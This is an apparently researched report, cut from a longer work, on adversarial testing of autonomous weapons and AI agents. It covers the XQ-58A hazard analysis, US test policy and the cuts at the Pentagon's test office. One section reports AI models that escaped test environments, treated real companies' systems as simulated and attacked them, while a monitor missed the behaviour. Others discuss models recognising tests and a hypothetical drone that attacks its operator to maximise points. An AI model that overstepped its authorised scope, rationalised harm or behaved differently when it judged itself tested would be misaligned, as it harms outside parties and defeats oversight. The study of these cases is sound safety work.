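Shutting the agent off early also distorts the results. Testers cannot learn whether the strange tactic would have worked, and the completed runs are mostly those in which the agent behaved conventionally. Testers should therefore record each intervention and replay the moment in simulation to see what the agent would have done next.

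CNAS recommends involving test staff and operators early, because novel tactics can hinder adoption even when they improve performance. It also says test safety policies should reflect the lower risk to life when nobody is on board. A manoeuvre that would injure a pilot may be acceptable in an uncrewed aircraft if it does not endanger a crewed one nearby.

### A hazard analysis before the first flight

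The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet, so it carries no safety pilot. The U.S. Air Force announced in *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* that neural networks first flew it on 25 July 2023, for three hours over the Eglin test range in Florida. According to DVIDS, the algorithms had matured over millions of hours in simulation.

Before that flight, test engineer Ryan Bowers and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for hazards by reasoning instead of running more simulations. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the protections already in place. The aircraft's computer limited the size of each command and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The agent had trained to stay within limits and could disable itself, and the remote pilot could also disconnect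 it.

Their method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a crash or an injury, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they send and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to mistime it, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
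4. Work out why a person or program might do so.

Thomas illustrates the method with an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and about to land. Its software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways motion at altitude and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high. The operator has a report of acceptable wind on the ground, so they expect the aircraft to land and request another attempt. The software aborts again, and the fuel runs down while the operator delays the command to force a landing. No part has broken, and both the operator and the software have acted reasonably on the information they had.

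On the XQ-58A, the analysis found gaps in the safety measures themselves:

| Safety measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Limits on each command | Allowed dangerous combinations of commands, and growing oscillations |
| Automatic disabling of the agent | Testers could not easily change its bounds, so they could try it out only by approaching the real limits |
| "Autonomy mode" on the remote pilot's display | Did not always mean that the agent was in control |
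| Scripted manoeuvre for handing control back | Introduced new risks of its own |

In an invented example of the flaw the analysis found, a limiter allows a 5 g turn and a roll of 120° per second together, although the wing can withstand only one of these at a time. The third gap was potentially catastrophic because the remote pilot and the agent could each act on wrong information about who was in control.

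### Why the earlier reviews missed these gaps

Bowers and Thomas carried out the analysis after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews, according to the abstract of their 2023 paper, which MIT AeroAstro published. The gaps were mostly in how components interacted. A limiter that clips every command to its permitted range passes when checked on its own. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents, so the dangerous interactions arose only when engineers combined them.

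Traditional hazard reviews tend to start with failures and their likelihood. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner applied STPA to a remotely piloted model airliner and deliberately left out probabilities. Their team therefore could not dismiss a mistake by saying an operator would never make it, and had to ask what might make it seem sensible. Drawing the control diagram also exposed team members' wrong assumptions about their own aircraft.

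Bowers and Thomas assumed that the neural network "could do anything at any time", so they didn't need to understand it. They asked only whether the protection around it would work whatever it did. Adversarial testing uses the same worst-case reasoning, and here the agent itself was treated as the adversary. A search program could also have found the dangerous command combinations if its simulator modelled the loads on the wing. It would have missed the ambiguous display unless the simulation included the display and a pilot who could misread it.

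The method has limitations. Bowers and Thomas held three sessions that took 11 days, including training. The design was already fixed by then, so some problems got only a "band-aid", usually a restriction in the test procedures. They recommend doing the analysis during design. McCafferty and Bumgardner found 73 unsafe uses of 33 commands, but they could not use the method to determine whether their batteries were powerful enough. The method also doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, so engineers still need simulation and flight tests.

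### What carried over from simulation

The ACE dogfights took place three years ago, and later tests in the X-62A show more clearly what carries over from simulation to a real aircraft. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, test school students worked with Lockheed Martin to train AI agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that developers built dozens of agents, moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators and flew at least five of them that autumn.

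The agents trained in simple simulations whose conditions varied at random. For example, if engineers vary the simulated aircraft's response time between one and three seconds, and the real aircraft takes 2.2 seconds, the agent has already trained with a similar delay. It could still fail if the real aircraft took four seconds to respond.

In flight, the agents mostly performed the rolls, pulls and weaves that the crews expected from the simulations. The basic skill of controlling a fighter had also carried over from simulation to flight in December 2022. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and that engineers could recreate in-flight behaviour in simulation, correct it and send an update within hours. A simulator is therefore useful for diagnosing even a fault that it failed to predict.

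The missiles in Have Remy were simulated, however. The flights confirmed that the agents could fly their evasive manoeuvres, but any conclusion about whether those manoeuvres would defeat a real missile still depended on the missile model.

### What appeared only in flight

To turn left, one Have Remy agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A ground simulator can display such a turn, but the people watching don't feel it. The crew's reaction matters in evaluating the agent only if the agent will fight with people on board, so testers need to know early how the armed forces will use it.

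In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to track the target, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Using a real sensor removed part of the advantage the AI had had since 2020. Infrared sensors can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky, according to Search, and radars can give ambiguous ranges and speeds. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes this as a step towards combining several sensors.

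The Air Force is flying prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. One of them, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in the software that keeps the aircraft under control and within its limits, not in an AI that chooses tactics. A simulator using the same wrong values would have shown a normal take-off.

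The company's president told Trimble, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot has made almost 700,000 flights, but the new one, designed for hard manoeuvres, had made only about 43. Even 43 flights without a fault would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 7%. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response supported its decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". In other words, the service would rather lose an uncrewed prototype in California than discover the fault in a war.

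## AI agents that misjudged or recognised a simulated test

In 2026, tests of general-purpose AI models harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, learn from huge amounts of text and can work through long tasks as agents. Armed forces now use AI agents, for example in the Pentagon's Agent Network, and Pentagon rules encourage the rapid adoption of new models.

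Developers test the hacking skills of such models on cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs several, which it describes as simulated networks that experts build for a model to attack from start to finish. The model plays the adversary and is also the system under test. Unlike an autopilot, it reads a description of the exercise and can reason about whether its surroundings are real.

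### Exercises that reached the internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

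All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but did not list which systems it could attack. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

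| Model | How it treated the real systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called the internet a simulation | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
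| Internal research model | Concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet | Broke into one outside organisation's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Assumed the systems were part of the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's data | The model used up its computing budget |

The first row covers four runs against the same company. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon its task, but another configuration mistake blocked the command. Seven later attempts to give up also failed.

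In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). It reasoned that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones because their instructions described a simulation, but it changed its mind within six weeks.

### The evidence the models discounted

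Mythos 5 had many signs that its surroundings were real. When it encountered a check against automated sign-ups, it wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that publishing harmful software on the real internet would not be acceptable, and then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as a scripted part of the simulation.

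In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic tested whether the model could have read this evidence correctly. Researchers showed each response that Mythos 5 had received from a system to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was weighing the question.

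The researchers also replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before it committed to its plan, with edited evidence. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them, about the same share as without the edits. It avoided its original route in every replay only when a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

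Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to prohibitions but not to proof that the company was real, which it had already accepted. It accessed the company's site in some way in about 69% of unedited replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and an explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero. Testers can therefore prevent some harm by listing the permitted targets, though the effect of a reminder may fade. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

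Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

Anthropic noted in July that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

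A program that monitors transcripts for dangerous behaviour would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

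### A hardened network with no defenders

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

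Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

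GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions were favourable. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and although the range had automatic protection, no person or AI watched for intruders and responded.

If defenders had, hypothetically, a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack that needs 15.4 hours would succeed about 20% of the time, and one that needs 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, would have a 57% chance of success. The newer model's greater speed made little difference on an undefended range, but it could decide the outcome on a defended one. A model might also work more quietly if it expected defenders, which AISI's test did not measure.

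Real defenders vary widely in how well they respond to attacks. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports on two exercises in which human red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained initial access to a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. A simulated range with no defenders might have predicted fairly well how an attack on the government organisation would go.

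A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The runs are good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from that position, but weak evidence that they could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

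AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them. The test may understate what the models can do and still overstate how often they would succeed against a well-guarded network. The owners of a military network could use such models as an adversary that adapts to their system, provided that the copy of the network under attack has no route to the outside.

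### When a system can tell a test from real use

Test recognition is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues built on that work with newer models and tests in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

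Researchers usually summarise such scores with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues had measured AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 models and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model from each of the three big American developers doing best in its family. Those models are older than the ones in AISI's December test, so current models may well do better.

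The results depend on how the benchmark is designed. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for another, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model had produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores for real use, because transcripts from Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer.

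A short calculation shows why recognition weakens a clean result. Let *r* be the probability that the system treats a test as a test, and *m* the probability that it mistakes real use for a test. Let *f*ₜ be its failure rate when it treats the situation as a test, and *f*ᵤ its failure rate when it treats the situation as real use. Then:

failure rate in tests = *r* · *f*ₜ + (1 − *r*) · *f*ᵤ

failure rate in real use = *m* · *f*ₜ + (1 − *m*) · *f*ᵤ

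The two rates are equal if the system cannot tell the situations apart (*r* = *m*) or behaves the same in both (*f*ₜ = *f*ᵤ). With *r* at 90% and *m* at 10%, they can differ greatly:

| Behaviour | *f*ₜ | *f*ᵤ | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| More careful when it recognises a test | 0% | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| More reckless when it recognises a test | 30% | 0% | 27% | 3% |

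The careful system has a 55% chance of passing 30 tests without a failure. If it does, testers using the earlier formula would rule out a failure rate above about 10%, although the rate in real use is 18%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% failure rate in testing more precisely.

The reckless system behaves like the models Anthropic tested when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way, so these rates may exaggerate how often the models would cause harm in real use. But the reckless system's 3% failure rate in the table comes entirely from mistaking real use for a test, and Mythos 5 appears to have made that mistake on the live internet.

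Adversarial testing may make it easier for an agent to recognise a simulation, because searching for failures tends to produce contrived situations, such as tasks with no permitted solution. Testers can check whether this affects behaviour by running the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs of realism, as Anthropic did in its replays. If behaviour changes with those signs, testers can't assume the measured failure rate applies to real use. Consistent behaviour makes the result more trustworthy, but only for the signs they tried.

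### Navigation software

The published measurements concern language models, but most of the systems in earlier chapters are much narrower. The software in RAPT's underwater vehicle received positions, obstacles, currents and battery levels. It had no instructions to read, and its task did not require it to represent the idea of a test. If such a vehicle behaves differently at sea than in simulation, the likely cause is an ordinary sim-to-real gap, such as the wrong tidal data at Keyport.

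Narrow software can still react to features that exist only in a test. For example, a controller trained in a simulator may come to depend on unnaturally clean sensor readings. Developers can also deliberately program software to recognise a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had done this in its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them.

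Testers of a narrow system can look for such differences directly by training a separate program to distinguish simulated sensor data from recordings made at sea. If the program does no better than chance, the navigation software probably can't tell the two apart either. If it succeeds, engineers know which differences to remove, but must still check whether the navigation software responds to them. A drone in which a language model plans the mission and conventional software steers would need both this check and the tests for language models.

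### The drone that never attacked its operator

On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023), Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. After it was told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate.

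An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then corrected himself, saying he had meant a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, but he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

The reasoning behind it is sound, however. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for destroying each of ten radar sites, and the operator forbids attacks on four. Obeying earns 60 points, while removing the operator and attacking every site earns 100. A program that learns only from points will therefore remove the operator unless the penalty for doing so is more than 40 points. If only that act is penalised, the drone can still earn 100 points by destroying the tower instead. A search could find both methods, but only in a simulator that allows the drone to attack its own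 side.

Critics of autonomous weapons argued that even the corrected story showed the need for international law to guarantee human control. Wood replies that the drone in the story was already under human control, since the operator could veto its attacks. He adds that tests exist to find this kind of behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail its review and go back for more work. If every bad result led to calls to cancel a programme, developers would have a reason to avoid difficult tests or hide their results.

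Exposing behaviour that engineers can then work to correct is a good defence of adversarial testing, as long as the test stays inside the simulator. Anthropic's exercises also exposed such behaviour, but it occurred on other people's computers, and in the earliest case the company took about seven months to notice.

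## The US rules and the test offices, 2023 to 2026

Testers' chances of finding a weapon's dangerous behaviour before an enemy does depend partly on their rules and staffing. Since 2023, US policy has required tests of autonomous weapons to account for an enemy who adapts. In 2025 the Pentagon published advice on how to test such weapons and ordered its independent test office to cut its staff by more than half.

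### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its test requirements cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

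Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or consult the operator. These requirements apply however the armed forces buy the weapon, and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme.

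The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and human mistakes, but also jamming, decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If an enemy tricks a weapon into attacking the wrong target, the weapon has failed, even if all its parts worked. Developers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive doesn't require the lowest possible risk because a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the policy keeps threshold testing, but it adds an adaptive enemy to the conditions.

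Testing continues after the first operational test. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states. For example, if an update lets a patrol drone land and wait for a target, waiting is a new state, and DOT&E can order tests of it. If the update also lets the drone go straight from waiting to attacking, DOT&E can require a new operational test of the whole system.

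For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Rapid reprogramming is useful against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. But the directive does not explicitly require testers to train a new opponent after each repair, and the repaired versions of KataGo lost to opponents trained after the repairs.

### Senior approval and its exceptions

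Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The director of DOT&E has no vote, but the office has a representative on the working group that advises the reviewers.

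Before fielding, the reviewers verify that tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". That wording is weaker than the general policy, because scripted radio jamming at a fixed time also counts as a possible adversary action.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that applied when it was approved. The rule covers more than algorithms because a weapon can become less safe without any change to its software. However, a new countermeasure leads to a review only if someone expects it.

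Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, since its crew can stop it from firing at incoming missiles. Defensive weapons can still endanger friendly aircraft, as the shootdowns of 2003 showed. Exempt weapons must pass the directive's tests, but the three officials do not check the results.

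A weapon's intended use can also keep it out of the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. It gives the example of the American defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets themselves. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Testers of such a drone should check whether a fault or an enemy could switch it into the fully autonomous mode that its owners do not intend to use.

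The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the directive's separate section on testing. The armed forces would therefore still have to test the weapon, but the senior officials would not have to verify that they had. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

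### How adaptive, and how confident?

The directive's glossary defines neither an adaptive adversary nor sufficient confidence, which leaves much of the test's difficulty to the people who plan it.

| The directive's wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Adaptive adversaries" | How skilled the adversary is, how many attempts it gets and what it knows about the weapon |
| "Realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Who decides which enemy actions qualify |
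| "Sufficient confidence" | Which failure rate testers must rule out, and with how much certainty |
| "Acceptable levels" of unintended engagements | What those levels are |

Suppose an enemy has 20 practicable countermeasures, and one of them always defeats the weapon. A red team that picks one at random and repeats it in all ten trials has a 5% chance of finding the weakness. If the team switches to a new countermeasure after each failure, its chance rises to 50%. A search program that tries all 20 in an accurate simulator is certain to find the weakness. The team that switches and the search program both adapt, so a tester could claim that either meets the directive, although the program is twice as likely to find the weakness.

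The directive also does not specify how much confidence in a weapon's reliability the tests must provide. Thirty trials without a failure, for example, rule out only failure rates above about one in ten. A more precise rule could require testers to report the adversary's computing budget, its access to the weapon's software and the failure rate it achieved, much as Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go programs.

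There is a reasonable case for leaving some terms open, but each weapon's limits on error can still be written down before its test. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended another of the Pentagon's terms, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. An interceptor with seconds to stop a missile also needs different limits on error from a drone that searches for hours. If those limits are left unwritten until the test, a programme's managers may choose an easy adversary, as the sponsors of Millennium Challenge did when they restricted Red.

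Vague definitions can also affect how testers score a simulation. In an example from Just Security, an operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Programmers who write software to search for unintended engagements must decide whether to count those attacks, and depending on their choice, the software may report hundreds of them or none.

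### An update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest version available to compare with test practice.

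NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific test protocols for AI. The directive sets goals for AI, such as robustness and rapid reprogramming, but no procedure for measuring them. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials were to review the methods before any were published, and some could remain classified.

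The memorandum's definition of robustness is useful for adversarial testing because it covers a system's ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By contrast, the AI principles in the 2023 directive call for testing within a system's defined uses. An enemy has good reason to push a weapon beyond its intended conditions, so tests confined to them leave out many of the enemy's best options. Simulators are also least likely to be valid outside those conditions, as the F-35's virtual range showed, so the broader definition creates more work for the engineers who validate them.

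Other parts of the memorandum affect testing indirectly. It called for a plan for more computing power that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces rely on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The approval requirement would help testers, because an unannounced change to a model could invalidate their earlier results. But it also ordered the government to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", which leaves less time to test each one.

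Critics objected mainly to the memorandum's treatment of rights. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

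### A guidebook that nobody has to follow

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook offers methods for many of the problems that the directive leaves to testers. Its main audience is the independent government teams that run developmental tests. It sets out 29 methods and best practices, and adversarial testing is one of six under test strategy. Several of the others resemble work in earlier chapters:

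| Method in the guidebook | What such a method generally involves | Similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Automated outlier search and boundary testing | Software looks for unusual results and for places where behaviour changes | RAPT |
| Failure path testing | Testers follow the sequences of events that can lead to a failure | Adaptive stress testing |
| Automatic domain randomization | A simulator varies its conditions so that results do not depend on one setting | Have Remy's missile-evading agents |
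| System-theoretic process analysis | Engineers look for dangerous commands and misleading feedback | The XQ-58A hazard analysis |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor takes over when the system approaches a limit | The X-62A's safety trips |

These methods serve different purposes, so a programme would normally need several. Runtime assurance, for example, protects a vehicle during a test but does not find the attack that would defeat it. The guidebook also covers assurance cases, structured arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. Testers can use an assurance case to record a failed attack together with how hard the attacker tried.

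Only about two of the document's roughly 200 pages are specifically about adversarial testing, compared with about eight for modelling and simulation. Two pages are too few to explain how to build, train and validate an opponent for a particular weapon, although other sections cover some of the skills a test team would need.

The guidebook acknowledges unsolved problems. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Black-box components perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. Models and measures for teams of humans and machines are not yet mature. The guidebook also warns that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

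The guidebook is advice and "not a directive". It assigns no organisational responsibilities, so it cannot make a programme office pay for an adversary or give testers access to a contractor's software. The advantage is flexibility, since the guidebook is meant to be updated as methods improve. Someone writing a fixed rule in 2021 would not have anticipated the opponent that beat KataGo in 2022.

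Neither document covers all the AI that armed forces now use. The 2023 directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. The guidebook leaves out decision aids that take no physical action. The Pentagon's Agent Network therefore appears to fall outside both when it only presents options to commanders. Yet bad advice from such a system could lead a commander to attack the wrong target, and an enemy could try to mislead the system.

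### A red team outside the laboratory

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team for AI-enabled ground and air vehicles. Its premise is that although researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI in controlled settings, this does not prove the attacks would work in the field.

An attack can succeed much less often in the field than in the laboratory. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack fools an image classifier 90% of the time in the laboratory. In the field it also needs a suitable view, which occurs half the time, and the vehicle's other sensors must fail to correct the mistake, which happens in 40% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 18% of the time. A commander who saw only the laboratory result would greatly overestimate the threat. But even a modest success rate may be worth exploiting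 if the enemy can choose the view and attack many vehicles.

Field results will also depend on what the attackers know. With black-box access, they can only observe how the vehicle responds, while white-box access lets them inspect its code and weights. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with gray-box access, which lies between the two. An attack that works only with white-box access matters most if the enemy could steal the software or capture a vehicle. But testers shouldn't dismiss an attack because finding it required privileged access, since people later used the ring attack on KataGo without such access.

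SABER complements simulation because it tests real equipment. Engineers could use such field trials to check the most serious attacks that a simulator finds.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked there at the time, 82 of them civilians. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

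The office also had vacant posts, so the cut looks larger when measured by authorised positions. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, gives GAO's figures:

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 126 authorised civilian posts | 30 civilian posts ordered, with 45 positions by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
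| Programmes per position | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row is a rough comparison, because not everyone in the office oversees programmes. It also leaves out contractors, whose support Hegseth ended within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The plan removed 52 civilians then on staff, whose pay could account for only a small part of that sum, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending.

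GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO feared that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

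These cuts affect autonomous weapons because, under the Department of Defense's directive, DOT&E oversees the development of standards for realistic operational tests, evaluates whether weapons under its oversight meet them, and decides which later changes need more testing. Judging whether a simulated opponent is strong enough requires people who understand both the weapon and the AI. An overloaded official can confirm that a test plan includes an adversary but may not be able to tell that it is weak.

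Rapid acquisition also makes oversight harder. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programmes that use it. By February 2026, according to Scanlon, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

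The 2023 directive requires tests of autonomous weapons on every acquisition route, even if DOT&E does not oversee the tests. When a weapon is not on DOT&E's oversight list, the service buying it has more control over whether the tests are adequate. The service's operational testers can still do good work, but that work is not also checked by an office that reports directly to the secretary of defense.

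### Is faster fielding worth the risk?

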